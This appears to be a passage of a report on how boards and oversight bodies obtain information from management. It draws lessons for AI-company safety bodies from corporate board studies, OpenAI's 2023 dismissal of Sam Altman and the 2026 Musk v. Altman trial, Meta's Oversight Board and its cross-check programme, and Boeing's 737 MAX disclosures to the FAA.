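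A veto can be useful even if the board rarely refuses a proposal, because a chief executive who expects a refusal may change the proposal or drop it. The minutes show that directors at two companies thought the annual budget was much too high. One board told the chief executive to write a new budget. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it unchanged. The second board already had the information it needed to object, so more information would probably not have helped.

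Personal ties may explain some of this reluctance. Tung describes a study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim of boards at the hundred largest US companies from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two things from a list that included university, military service, home region, academic discipline and industry. Boards with a majority of formally independent directors paid chief executives no less than other boards. Average pay was $12.8 million, but it was $3.3 million lower where most directors were both formally independent and free of social ties. Such ties would be hard to avoid on a safety body, since many people who understand advanced AI have studied the same subjects and worked in the same few companies.

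In another case from the minutes, a chief executive who was good at starting projects but poor at daily management regularly reported a set of operating figures to the board, then stopped as the figures worsened. The directors took many months to agree that he was the wrong person for the job. After some of them told him so, he left for another company. The case suggests a modest but useful precaution for consent bodies. Management should report the same test results at every meeting, rather than give occasional briefings on whatever seems important that month, so that directors can notice when a result is missing.

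These companies are unusual in that ministers choose the directors, who receive between $185 and $350 a meeting and have no direct financial reason to maximise the company's value. In that respect the directors may resemble members of a safety trust more than ordinary corporate directors. The minutes also leave out private conversations between directors and executives, so Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach may have missed disagreements settled before a meeting.

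### From profits to catastrophic risk

The findings about how boards work probably apply fairly well to safety bodies. Directors who are shown only one option are limited whether they are deciding on a budget or a test threshold. The findings about performance are harder to apply, because Duchin and colleagues count any loss of profit as a failure, and a safety body may reduce profit on purpose, for example by delaying a model until security improves. If poorly informed outsiders made companies less profitable partly by making them more cautious, the same directors might have made an AI company safer. But they might equally have blocked harmless changes and approved dangerous ones, and profit figures cannot show the difference.

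Even a listed AI company's share price does not solve this problem, because it reflects what investors expect to gain or lose, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Stock analysts forecast earnings, and few would try to estimate how close a model is to a dangerous capability.

Researchers could build a rough substitute for the index of information cost by counting the outside groups that test a company's models, measuring how much their estimates of a model's abilities differ, and checking those estimates against later results. A company with few testers, wide disagreement and large errors would have high information costs in much the same sense as in the study of US boards. One weakness of this measure is that testers who all relied on the access and documents the company gave them might agree with each other and still be wrong.

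The larger difficulty is that catastrophes are rare. Suppose that a company has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year if its safety body is poorly informed, and a 1% chance if it is well informed. Over ten years, six companies of the first kind would average 1.2 accidents in total, and six of the second kind would average 0.6. The chance that neither group would have an accident is 16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,300 years of company experience in each group, or nearly 400 years with six companies in each.

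An experiment on decisions would need far less data. Researchers could give panels of experienced directors the same proposal to loosen a safety rule. Half of the panels would get only management's memo, and the rest would also get the full test records. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second approved the proposal, about 40 panels of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. The experiment could also compare having the raw records with having a technical adviser or being able to question the engineer who wrote the tests. It would measure how each source of information affects a vote, but not how many accidents the better votes would prevent.

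## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

Unlike the boards in those studies, OpenAI's board had the job of keeping a technology safe. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted what he told it. Five days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Much of the evidence about what the directors had known came out only in April and May 2026, when a federal court in Oakland, California, heard *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and supplied most of its early money, had sued the company and its leaders for abandoning its charitable purpose.

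### The board's powers and its sources

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the fast-growing business, according to the Californian broadcaster KION. The board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outside directors. Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive. McCauley testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

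The directors seem to have had no staff of their own. They had some outside advisers, but when they wanted evidence about Altman, they asked Sutskever to collect screenshots. Toner has said that Altman was their main source of information about the company. The outside directors were also not often at the company to learn things firsthand. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records lawyers questioning him in October 2025, Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. He did not think Toner had attended every meeting in person.

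### The directors' complaints

The best-known complaint concerns the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner testified she learned of from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that this did not surprise Toner, who was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Toner concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

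Shivon Zilis, a former director, similarly testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner had told the same story in a podcast two years before the trial. OpenAI's reply, quoted in Meyer's *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (2024), disputed none of Toner's facts. The company said it was "disappointed" that she kept returning to these issues, and it cited an independent review of the dismissal. In Altman's defence, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to matter much.

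Toner also alleged in the podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. He gave up control of the fund in spring 2024. The reply that Meyer quotes did not address the fund. Toner's allegation does not establish that Altman made money from the fund, since a person can own a fund on paper without sharing in its profits. Still, the directors needed to know about his ownership to judge whether he had a personal stake in the company's dealings. Altman has repeatedly said that he holds no direct stake in OpenAI, but he confirmed at the trial that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

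Her third allegation matters most for a safety body. She said that on several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly know how well those processes worked or what to change. This allegation is too general to check on its own, but two episodes from the trial make it more concrete. Both involve the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed new models before release.

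In one case, Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, released GPT-4 in India before the safety panel had reviewed it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 on preparing for advanced AI, described the release to the jury but did not think the risk had been huge. It was still one of the warning signs that led the board to act against Altman. Because Microsoft made the release, it is weak evidence about Altman's honesty and better evidence that a company can have a safety review on paper and fail to carry it out. Directors who receive only a description of the review process would not learn of such a failure.

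The other episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need the panel's review. A lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "No". Futurism's *Under Oath* notes that she testified under threat of perjury. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and made sure the model went through the review anyway.

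This complaint has the best support of the five, because Murati was a first-hand witness and wanted Altman to keep his job. But she now runs a competing company, and Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers rather than lied about what they said. Her testimony also concerns what he told her, not what he told the directors.

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that included some implied criticism of OpenAI. McCauley also accused Altman of then lying to another director by saying that McCauley intended to remove Toner, according to the account of McCauley's evidence in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Some of the objections to Toner were sincere. Sutskever thought that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported her removal. But if McCauley's account is right, the chief executive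 was misinforming the directors about one another. Audit access would not have revealed this, since no company record shows what a director privately wants. The directors could find out only by talking to one another.

### How the evidence reached the board

The board's case against Altman came from other executives. Toner testified that it started when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She said the dismissal had no single cause, and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

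Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He told the lawyers that it had not been feasible until several directors left the board in quick succession and most of those who remained were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. After he raised his concerns, either D'Angelo or all three outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and sent it to those three directors as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions disappear. He also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman.

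Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Field describes in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* how her material reached the board through Sutskever. When one of OpenAI's lawyers went through the memo with him, it emerged that he had checked little of it. All the screenshots in the section on GPT-4 Turbo were Murati's. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety panel or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo also claimed that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. This claim rested on Murati's account of what a colleague had told her, and Sutskever never asked the colleague. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has since denied that it fired Altman.

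The memo listed people the board could talk to, and Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up. He recalled no discussion with the other directors about interviewing the people listed. He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He also said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

With a direct channel, the directors no longer had to rely on Altman's version of events, but they did have to rely on what another executive had chosen to keep. An informant can select true items as easily as management can. The directors also had fewer independent witnesses than it may have seemed. They heard about GPT-4 Turbo from Sutskever, with documents from Murati, but Sutskever knew only what Murati had told him. Checking the safety panel's files and talking to Kwon once would probably have settled the main facts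 within a day.

### Altman's account and the WilmerHale review

Altman told the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and rejected the charge that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Even Murati's evidence is less damaging than it first sounds, because she said that her complaint was "about Sam creating chaos", not about safety, in testimony reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She objected that he told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job.

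The law firm WilmerHale, hired by a committee of OpenAI's new board in December 2023, carried out the most thorough inquiry. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the old board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

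Bret Taylor, the new chair, called the affair "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman" (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). He added that the old board had acted in good faith.

OpenAI cited the WilmerHale review in answer to Toner, but the review conflicts with her account less than that suggests. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and the main reason in that statement was that Altman's lack of candour hindered the board's work. The directors' problem was that they could not rely on what Altman told them, whether or not they believed that any particular model was dangerous. That is a serious problem for a safety body even if every product turns out to be harmless.

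The review does not vindicate the directors either. The published summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled them, and the board could have described its reasons accurately but been wrong about the facts. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Taylor and Larry Summers, who hired the firm, had joined the board after the crisis. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence but had been too far removed from the investigation to assess it.

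### What the trial decided

The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled the board. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late on both of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Because of their finding, they also did not need to consider whether Microsoft had assisted in a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

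The verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it. Fortune quotes her as saying she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Musk's side used the directors' complaints as evidence to attack Altman's credibility, but neither of the two claims depended on them alone.

Musk's side also paid David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance and former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe. That seems right as a standard for boards, but his answer is not evidence that the conduct took place. The assumption that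 there was no review also conflicts with the report that Murati made sure the review went ahead.

### Five days in November

The board announced the dismissal on a Friday, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It gave no examples. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that Murati would take over as interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president.

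The directors who dismissed Altman did not expect the reaction, and Sutskever had thought that employees would not "feel strongly either way". McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it could be consistent with the mission.

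She may have been right in principle, since a nonprofit founded to make AI safe might one day have to close rather than continue on a dangerous course. But employees would accept closure only if they believed OpenAI was on such a course, and the board had shown them nothing to suggest it was.

Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and thought the other directors were much more open to it. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. Microsoft briefly hired Altman. Sutskever then changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

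The directors had reasons to keep their evidence private. Sutskever had feared that his memos would leak. Anyone at OpenAI who saw the screenshots might well have guessed that they came from Murati, who was now running the company and did not want Altman gone. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification, although much of their case rested on material she had supplied. The directors had checked little of that material, so Altman could have disputed whatever they published. A complaint about a pattern of behavior is also hard to prove in public, because someone can explain away each incident separately.

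Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work" (quoted in California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*). He has called this a governance failure of its own kind. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal but not real authority over his job. In their model, a superior lacks real authority because he is poorly informed, but at OpenAI the employees' and investors' ability to wreck the company mattered at least as much.

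### Would better information have changed the outcome?

With their own staff or audit access, the directors could have proved more. They could have compared Altman's statements with the safety panel's files over several months, and would then have had examples to show employees without exposing Murati. WilmerHale did this kind of work in about three months, but by then Toner and McCauley had left the board.

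Even proof might not have won over the staff. Murati had first-hand knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo episode and still wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Sutskever, who had written the case for dismissal, reversed himself within days, by his own account out of fear for the company. The new board had WilmerHale's findings and expressed full confidence in Altman. These were some of the best-informed people involved, and they all ended up supporting him. Their support is weak evidence that the old board was wrong about his honesty, because they were judging under pressure or after the staff had shown what they might do. But it is fairly strong evidence that the facts about his candour, even if everyone had known them, would not have outweighed the threat of collapse.

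Good records might have helped more if they had led the directors to act earlier and take a smaller step than dismissal. If Toner and Zilis are right, the board knew by the end of 2022 that management was not telling it about major releases. It could have required advance notice of every release, with the safety panel's written decision attached, and refused any release without that decision. Toner has said the directors tried to improve their processes before the dismissal, evidently without much success.

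Under a consent rule, directors need far less evidence to delay a release than they would need to dismiss a chief executive. Suppose they think it 60% likely that a model has not had its safety review. That is ample reason to hold the release for a few days until someone produces the paperwork, but a poor basis for a dismissal. If the review did take place, the company loses little by waiting. The rule also requires management to persuade the board, whereas in November 2023 the board had to justify its decision to everyone else. Employees might resent a delayed launch, but few would expect it to destroy the company.

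The directors would still have needed a majority to adopt such a rule. Sutskever did not think a majority would support removing Altman until several directors had left, and directors who opposed removing him might also have resisted stricter reporting. Information would not have solved that problem, although a record of missing reviews might have persuaded an undecided director.

The board also lost some of its expertise because the dismissal failed. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. But the new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional committees, which gave it more ways to hear from employees than the old board had when it asked Sutskever for screenshots.

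## Meta's Oversight Board and the cross-check programme

Meta's Oversight Board is an outside body that reviews what the company removes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads and what it leaves up. It began taking cases in October 2020, when Meta was still called Facebook. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, who had no staff and got most of their evidence from two executives, the Board had its own money and full-time employees. It still learned the most important facts about Meta's cross-check programme from a newspaper.

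### Powers, money and staff

The Board rules on individual posts and accounts, usually after a user has appealed. Meta must carry out these rulings unless doing so could break the law, according to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The Board can also recommend changes to the company's rules. Meta must reply to these recommendations but may decline them, and it can change its rules without consulting the Board.

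Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust with its own chair, so it cannot take back money it has already paid in. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). The people who sort appeals and support the members work for the Board's own administration. Few safety bodies at AI companies have comparable arrangements for funding and staff.

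None of this gave the Board a right to inspect Meta's systems. Its staff received cases through software that Facebook had built, and they requested most other information by sending the company written questions. The Oversight Board's first transparency reports, published in October 2021, cover 156 of these questions. Facebook answered 130, answered 12 in part and declined to answer 14. For example, it refused several times to describe a user's earlier behaviour on the platform because it considered this irrelevant to the case.

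Appeals were the Board's other main source, and they exposed mistakes. By June 2021, users had submitted about 524,000 cases. The Board had decided 11 cases and overturned Facebook in eight. Facebook had admitted errors in 38 of the cases that the Board shortlisted, including some that the Board later decided. But until April 2021, users could appeal only if Facebook had removed their post, so a programme that kept posts up would rarely have produced an appeal.

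### What Facebook told the Board about cross-check

When Facebook's moderators or software found that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, the company normally removed it. If the user was in the cross-check programme, the post went to further reviewers before Facebook made a final decision. The company wanted to avoid wrongly removing posts by prominent people and organisations, which is a reasonable aim because such mistakes affect many readers.

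The programme could also lead to unequal treatment. Al Jazeera's verified page was in cross-check, and one of its posts about violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories stayed up under an exception for news reporting. An Egyptian user who was not in cross-check shared the same post, and Facebook removed it.

The Board encountered cross-check in its best-known case, which concerned Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook asked the Board whether the suspension was right and requested advice on suspending political leaders in general. It did not mention cross-check, although the Board later came to believe that the programme covered many of those leaders. The subject came up only when the Board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook answered that it gave some "high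 profile" accounts an additional review to reduce errors, and linked to its 2018 article about the system.

The Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* records that the Board asked Facebook 46 questions in the Trump case, and that Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. The seven refusals were 15% of the questions, compared with about 6% in the other cases in the transparency reports. Facebook would not tell the Board how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, or whether politicians had contacted it about the suspension. Its grounds included legal privilege, privacy, technical difficulty and the claim that the Board did not reasonably need the information.

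These refusals hurt the Board's work, but the Board knew about them. It wrote in its decision that, without answers about the news feed, it could not easily judge whether milder measures taken earlier would have been enough. On cross-check, however, Facebook had given an answer, and the Board could not tell what it left out.

In May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected to its indefinite length. It also recommended that Facebook explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and publish the programme's error rates alongside those of ordinary moderation. In June, Facebook (2021) said it was "implementing fully" the first recommendation, but it published no criteria for choosing accounts. It rejected the second, saying that its measurement systems were not designed for the "small number of decisions" that went through cross-check.

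### The disclosures of September 2021

Three months later, Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal described the programme from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had taken out of the company. Cross-check had grown to at least 5.8 million users in 2020. According to an internal review from 2019, up to 90% of the reports about posts in the programme had received no review, so posts that Facebook had initially judged to break its rules could stay up. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* adds that, according to Haugen's disclosures, such posts had collected billions of views.

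At a briefing on 22 September, Facebook told the Board that it completed fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day on average, which is a small number beside the millions of moderation decisions it made daily. That figure is compatible with a programme covering 5.8 million users, since 10,000 reviews a day would average about one review per user every 580 days. But the Board needed to know how many people the programme covered and how many of their posts went unreviewed, and a count of completed reviews doesn't show either. The more Facebook left unreviewed, the smaller that count would be. Facebook conceded that it should not have called the number small and that the phrase could mislead.

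Facebook disputed the 90% figure, saying it came from an analysis of anecdotal cases that did not meet its usual standards. It told the Board that cross-check moderators now reviewed 84% of flagged content. The two figures come from different years and may measure different things. The Board could not check either, so it asked for the underlying research. Even by Facebook's own figure, 16% of flagged content had not received the additional review that the company had described in the Trump case.

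On 21 October the Board publicly concluded that the Facebook team responsible for giving it information "has not been fully forthcoming" on cross-check. It called the omission from the Trump referral "not acceptable". It did not accuse Facebook of lying, and it acknowledged that it had "never directly asked" how large the programme was. Facebook denied that it exempted anyone from its rules.

### Why staff and money were not enough

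The Board already knew in the spring of 2021 that cross-check existed. Its own question had brought the programme up, and any member of staff could have found the 2018 article. It did not know how large the programme was or that many flagged posts never got their review. A follow-up question about the number of accounts might have revealed its size, so the Board bears some of the blame. But Facebook had described cross-check as a modest precaution against mistakes, and nothing in that description would have made a careful reader suspicious.

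With a larger staff, the Board could have sent more questions, but it would still have had to guess which ones mattered. In Dye's theory of disclosure, managers can withhold evidence because outsiders don't know it exists, and the 2019 review is a good example. The Board could not ask for a document it had never heard of, or treat Facebook's silence about it as a bad sign.

An auditor with access to Facebook's records would probably have exposed the problem by counting the accounts in cross-check and comparing the number of posts flagged with the number reviewed. This would have taken little work, but the auditor would have had to think of doing it. The Board could have made the search easier by asking Facebook to list every process that treated some accounts differently, with the number of accounts covered and the size of the backlog for each. It needed no new powers to ask for this, and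 if Facebook had refused, the Board would have known where to look. A safety body could similarly ask an AI company to list every model and use that it has exempted from its normal tests.

A direct channel from staff to the Board might have worked too, since people inside Facebook had written the 2019 review. Haugen took her documents to the press and to the US securities regulator, which runs a whistleblower programme with legal protections. The Oversight Board announced a meeting with her only in October, after the story was out. It is unclear whether she or her colleagues would have gone to the Board earlier if it had offered them a confidential route. They would have had to believe that it could act on the information, and on policy it could only make recommendations.

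That weakness also limits the comparison with a body whose consent is required. Facebook did not need the Board's approval to run cross-check, so the Board could not withhold it when Facebook's answers were vague. A body with a veto over policy could have refused to approve the programme until it saw the figures, but it would still have needed to know which figures to demand.

### Documents, an opinion and its recommendations

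Publicity got the Board much of the information it had failed to get by asking Facebook. Within about six weeks of the Journal's story, Facebook had briefed the Board, promised to provide more context in future cases and agreed to hand over the cross-check documents the Journal had reported on. In *To Treat Users Fairly, Facebook Must Commit to Transparency*, the Board thanked the journalists for bringing the information to light.

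Facebook also asked the Board for a policy advisory opinion, a formal set of recommendations on how to run the programme. The Board published it on 6 December 2022, after 14 months of work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*. The Board concluded that cross-check served Meta's business interests ahead of its human rights commitments. In an update to Facebook's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta described changes it had already made, including an annual check of who was on the lists and the requirements for being added.

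The Board made 32 recommendations, and in March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them in full or in part. This is a good rate for advice that Meta was free to ignore, but a count of accepted recommendations can overstate how much Meta changed. In 2021 Facebook had classified the recommendation on selection criteria as one it was "implementing fully", but the Board found that the result provided "no meaningful transparency" on those criteria. The Oversight Board's annual report for 2024 counts 74% of the 317 recommendations made since 2021 as implemented, in progress or covering work that Meta reports it already does. This figure has a similar weakness, because recommendations in the last group may have changed nothing.

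The Board set up a team to track what Meta does after it accepts a recommendation. This is a sensible use of independent staff, because once the Board knows about a programme, they can compare Meta's promises with its later reports and ask about the gaps year after year. Part-time members would struggle to do this.

### The rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hate speech worldwide. Three days later, an interviewer asked Michael McConnell, one of the Board's co-chairs, whether the Board had discussed the new hate speech rules. He replied that Meta's revision of them "actually came as a surprise to us" (NPR, *Meta Oversight Board co-chair responds to company's decision to end fact-checking*, 2025).

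His answer did not cover fact-checking, and the Board may have had some warning of that change. In *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*, the four co-chairs welcomed the end of the old programme. According to a note added above their statement, Meta had announced changes "beyond fact-checking" that morning.

More staff or a right to inspect records might not have helped the Board here, because perhaps only a few executives knew about the plan. Meta needed to have a duty to notify the Board before changing the rules. Even with notice, the Board might not have opposed everything in the package, since McConnell thought some of the old rules had suppressed one side of a live political debate. But the Board could have asked what evidence Meta had about the likely effects while the company was still deciding.

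The Oversight Board commented in April 2025, when Meta's new rules were already in force. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it objected that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta had also published nothing about any earlier assessment of their effects on human rights. One of the 17 recommendations the Board issued that day asked Meta to carry out such an assessment and report on its progress every six months.

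### The Board in 2026

By 2026 the Board's funding looked less secure. In April, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had made significant cuts, planned more and might stop funding the Board after 2028. The Board's staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions. In May, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would keep the Board running through 2028 and that Meta would continue to refer cases and answer questions. Tolomia noted that the amount was not public.

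An irrevocable trust protects a board from a sponsor that wants its money back after an unwelcome ruling, but it gives less protection if the sponsor can decide every few years whether to refill it. A board that expects to need more money in 2028 has some reason to avoid a serious quarrel with the company in 2027, even if no one at the company mentions the connection.

Cross-check came up again that autumn, this time because it had protected too few accounts. Before the US midterm elections, Meta mistakenly took action against the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement. The Oversight Board (2026) said on 20 October that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error, and that it "remains unclear" why No Kings accounts were not in cross-check. The Board had first asked Meta in May 2021 to explain how it chose accounts for the programme.

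## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator with its own staff and a board without safety reports

Meta's Oversight Board had staff but could not stop a change of policy. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had expert staff and could also keep an aircraft out of service, but Boeing misled one FAA group about software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's directors could have halted the 737 MAX too, but shareholders who later sued them alleged that the directors had no regular way of hearing about its safety.

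### What the software did

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient successor to the 737 NG. The fullest official account of what followed is a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true in an agreement with the Department of Justice (2021). The MAX had larger engines, and their size and position made its nose pitch up in a sharp, corkscrew-like turn at high speed. A passenger flight would not normally include that manoeuvre, but the FAA could have refused to certify an aircraft that behaved this way in tests.

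Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS could act only in those high-speed turns, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound).

Boeing later widened the range to Mach 0.2–0.8 for times when the aircraft registered a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Mach 0.2 is about 150 miles an hour near the ground, so MCAS could now act around takeoff and landing, when pilots have little height to recover. On both flights that crashed, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS soon after takeoff.

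### What Boeing told the training group

One FAA group judged whether the MAX met airworthiness standards. A separate one, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Pilots could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet. Level D generally meant sessions in a full-flight simulator, which were expensive for airlines and took pilots away from paying flights. Boeing made it a design goal that the MAX would require no training above Level B. Its chief technical pilot wrote in 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, he would be blamed for costing the company tens of millions of dollars.

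In June 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot and other employees told the training group that MCAS worked only in high-speed turns. Boeing then widened the range of speeds at which MCAS could activate and told the airworthiness group, but not the training group. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B pilot training, relying partly on the old description. The chief technical pilot noted in an email that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane".

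He does not seem to have known about the change at that point. He found out on 15 November 2016, when MCAS came on at low speed while he was flying the MAX in a simulator. He told a fellow technical pilot in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that no one had told them. A senior engineer then confirmed that MCAS could act outside the high-speed turns. Five days earlier, the chief technical pilot had written about a different change to the flight controls, warning that telling the regulators about it would be "a huge threat" to Level B.

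An FAA employee asked him about the simulator flight soon afterwards, and he did not mention the change. On 17 November the training group sent Boeing a draft of its report, which would determine what airlines' manuals had to contain. Boeing returned it five days later with a proposal to delete a reference to MCAS. The chief technical pilot commented that the two sides had agreed to leave it out "since it's outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request in January 2017. The group removed every mention of MCAS from the report and published it that July, with training set at Level B. The airlines' manuals did not mention MCAS either.

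The training group knowingly removed MCAS from the report, and nobody hid the deletion, but the group's reason for it was out of date. The group needed to compare the software it had heard about in 2015 with the software Boeing was going to sell. Comparing two drafts of the report line by line would not have helped.

### Why expert staff were not enough

Boeing had already given the missing fact to the FAA's airworthiness group. The two groups had different staff and reporting lines, and evidently neither passed on everything it heard. Without any new powers, the FAA could have required each group to tell the other about any change to the flight controls. An AI company could have the same problem if it briefs one committee on model releases and another on changes to its safety framework.

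A direct channel might have failed here, even with honest engineers. At least two engineers knew or suspected that MCAS worked at low speed, but nothing in the Justice Department's account suggests they knew what the training group believed. Employees can't report a false impression unless they know someone has it. The group could have sent the engineers who built MCAS a paragraph describing how it understood the system. A safety body could do the same with any briefing that matters to its decision.

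Audit access would have been more reliable. A list of every change to the flight controls since the 2015 briefing would have exposed the wider range, whatever the technical pilots chose to say. Just before the final decision, the group could also have required Boeing to sign a statement that the systems it had described were unchanged. The provisional approval already depended on that assumption, but Boeing could leave it uncorrected by saying nothing. A signed statement would have forced someone to admit the change or lie directly, and perhaps to check with the engineers first.

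How much the deception contributed to the crashes is less clear. The training decision applied to US airlines, but Lion Air of Indonesia and Ethiopian Airlines operated the two flights. The airworthiness group also knew about the wider range and approved the aircraft anyway. Even so, pilots who had read about MCAS would have had a better chance of recognising what was happening.

People also disagree about who was responsible. The Justice Department described a conspiracy carried out through two technical pilots. Victims' relatives called this account "limited" and offered the court a longer one, *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, 2024). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) spreads the blame much more widely. It describes a 2013 meeting, three years before the chief technical pilot's simulator flight, at which Boeing staff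 worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Democratic staff wrote the report, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes* notes, and also found "numerous oversight lapses and accountability gaps by the FAA".

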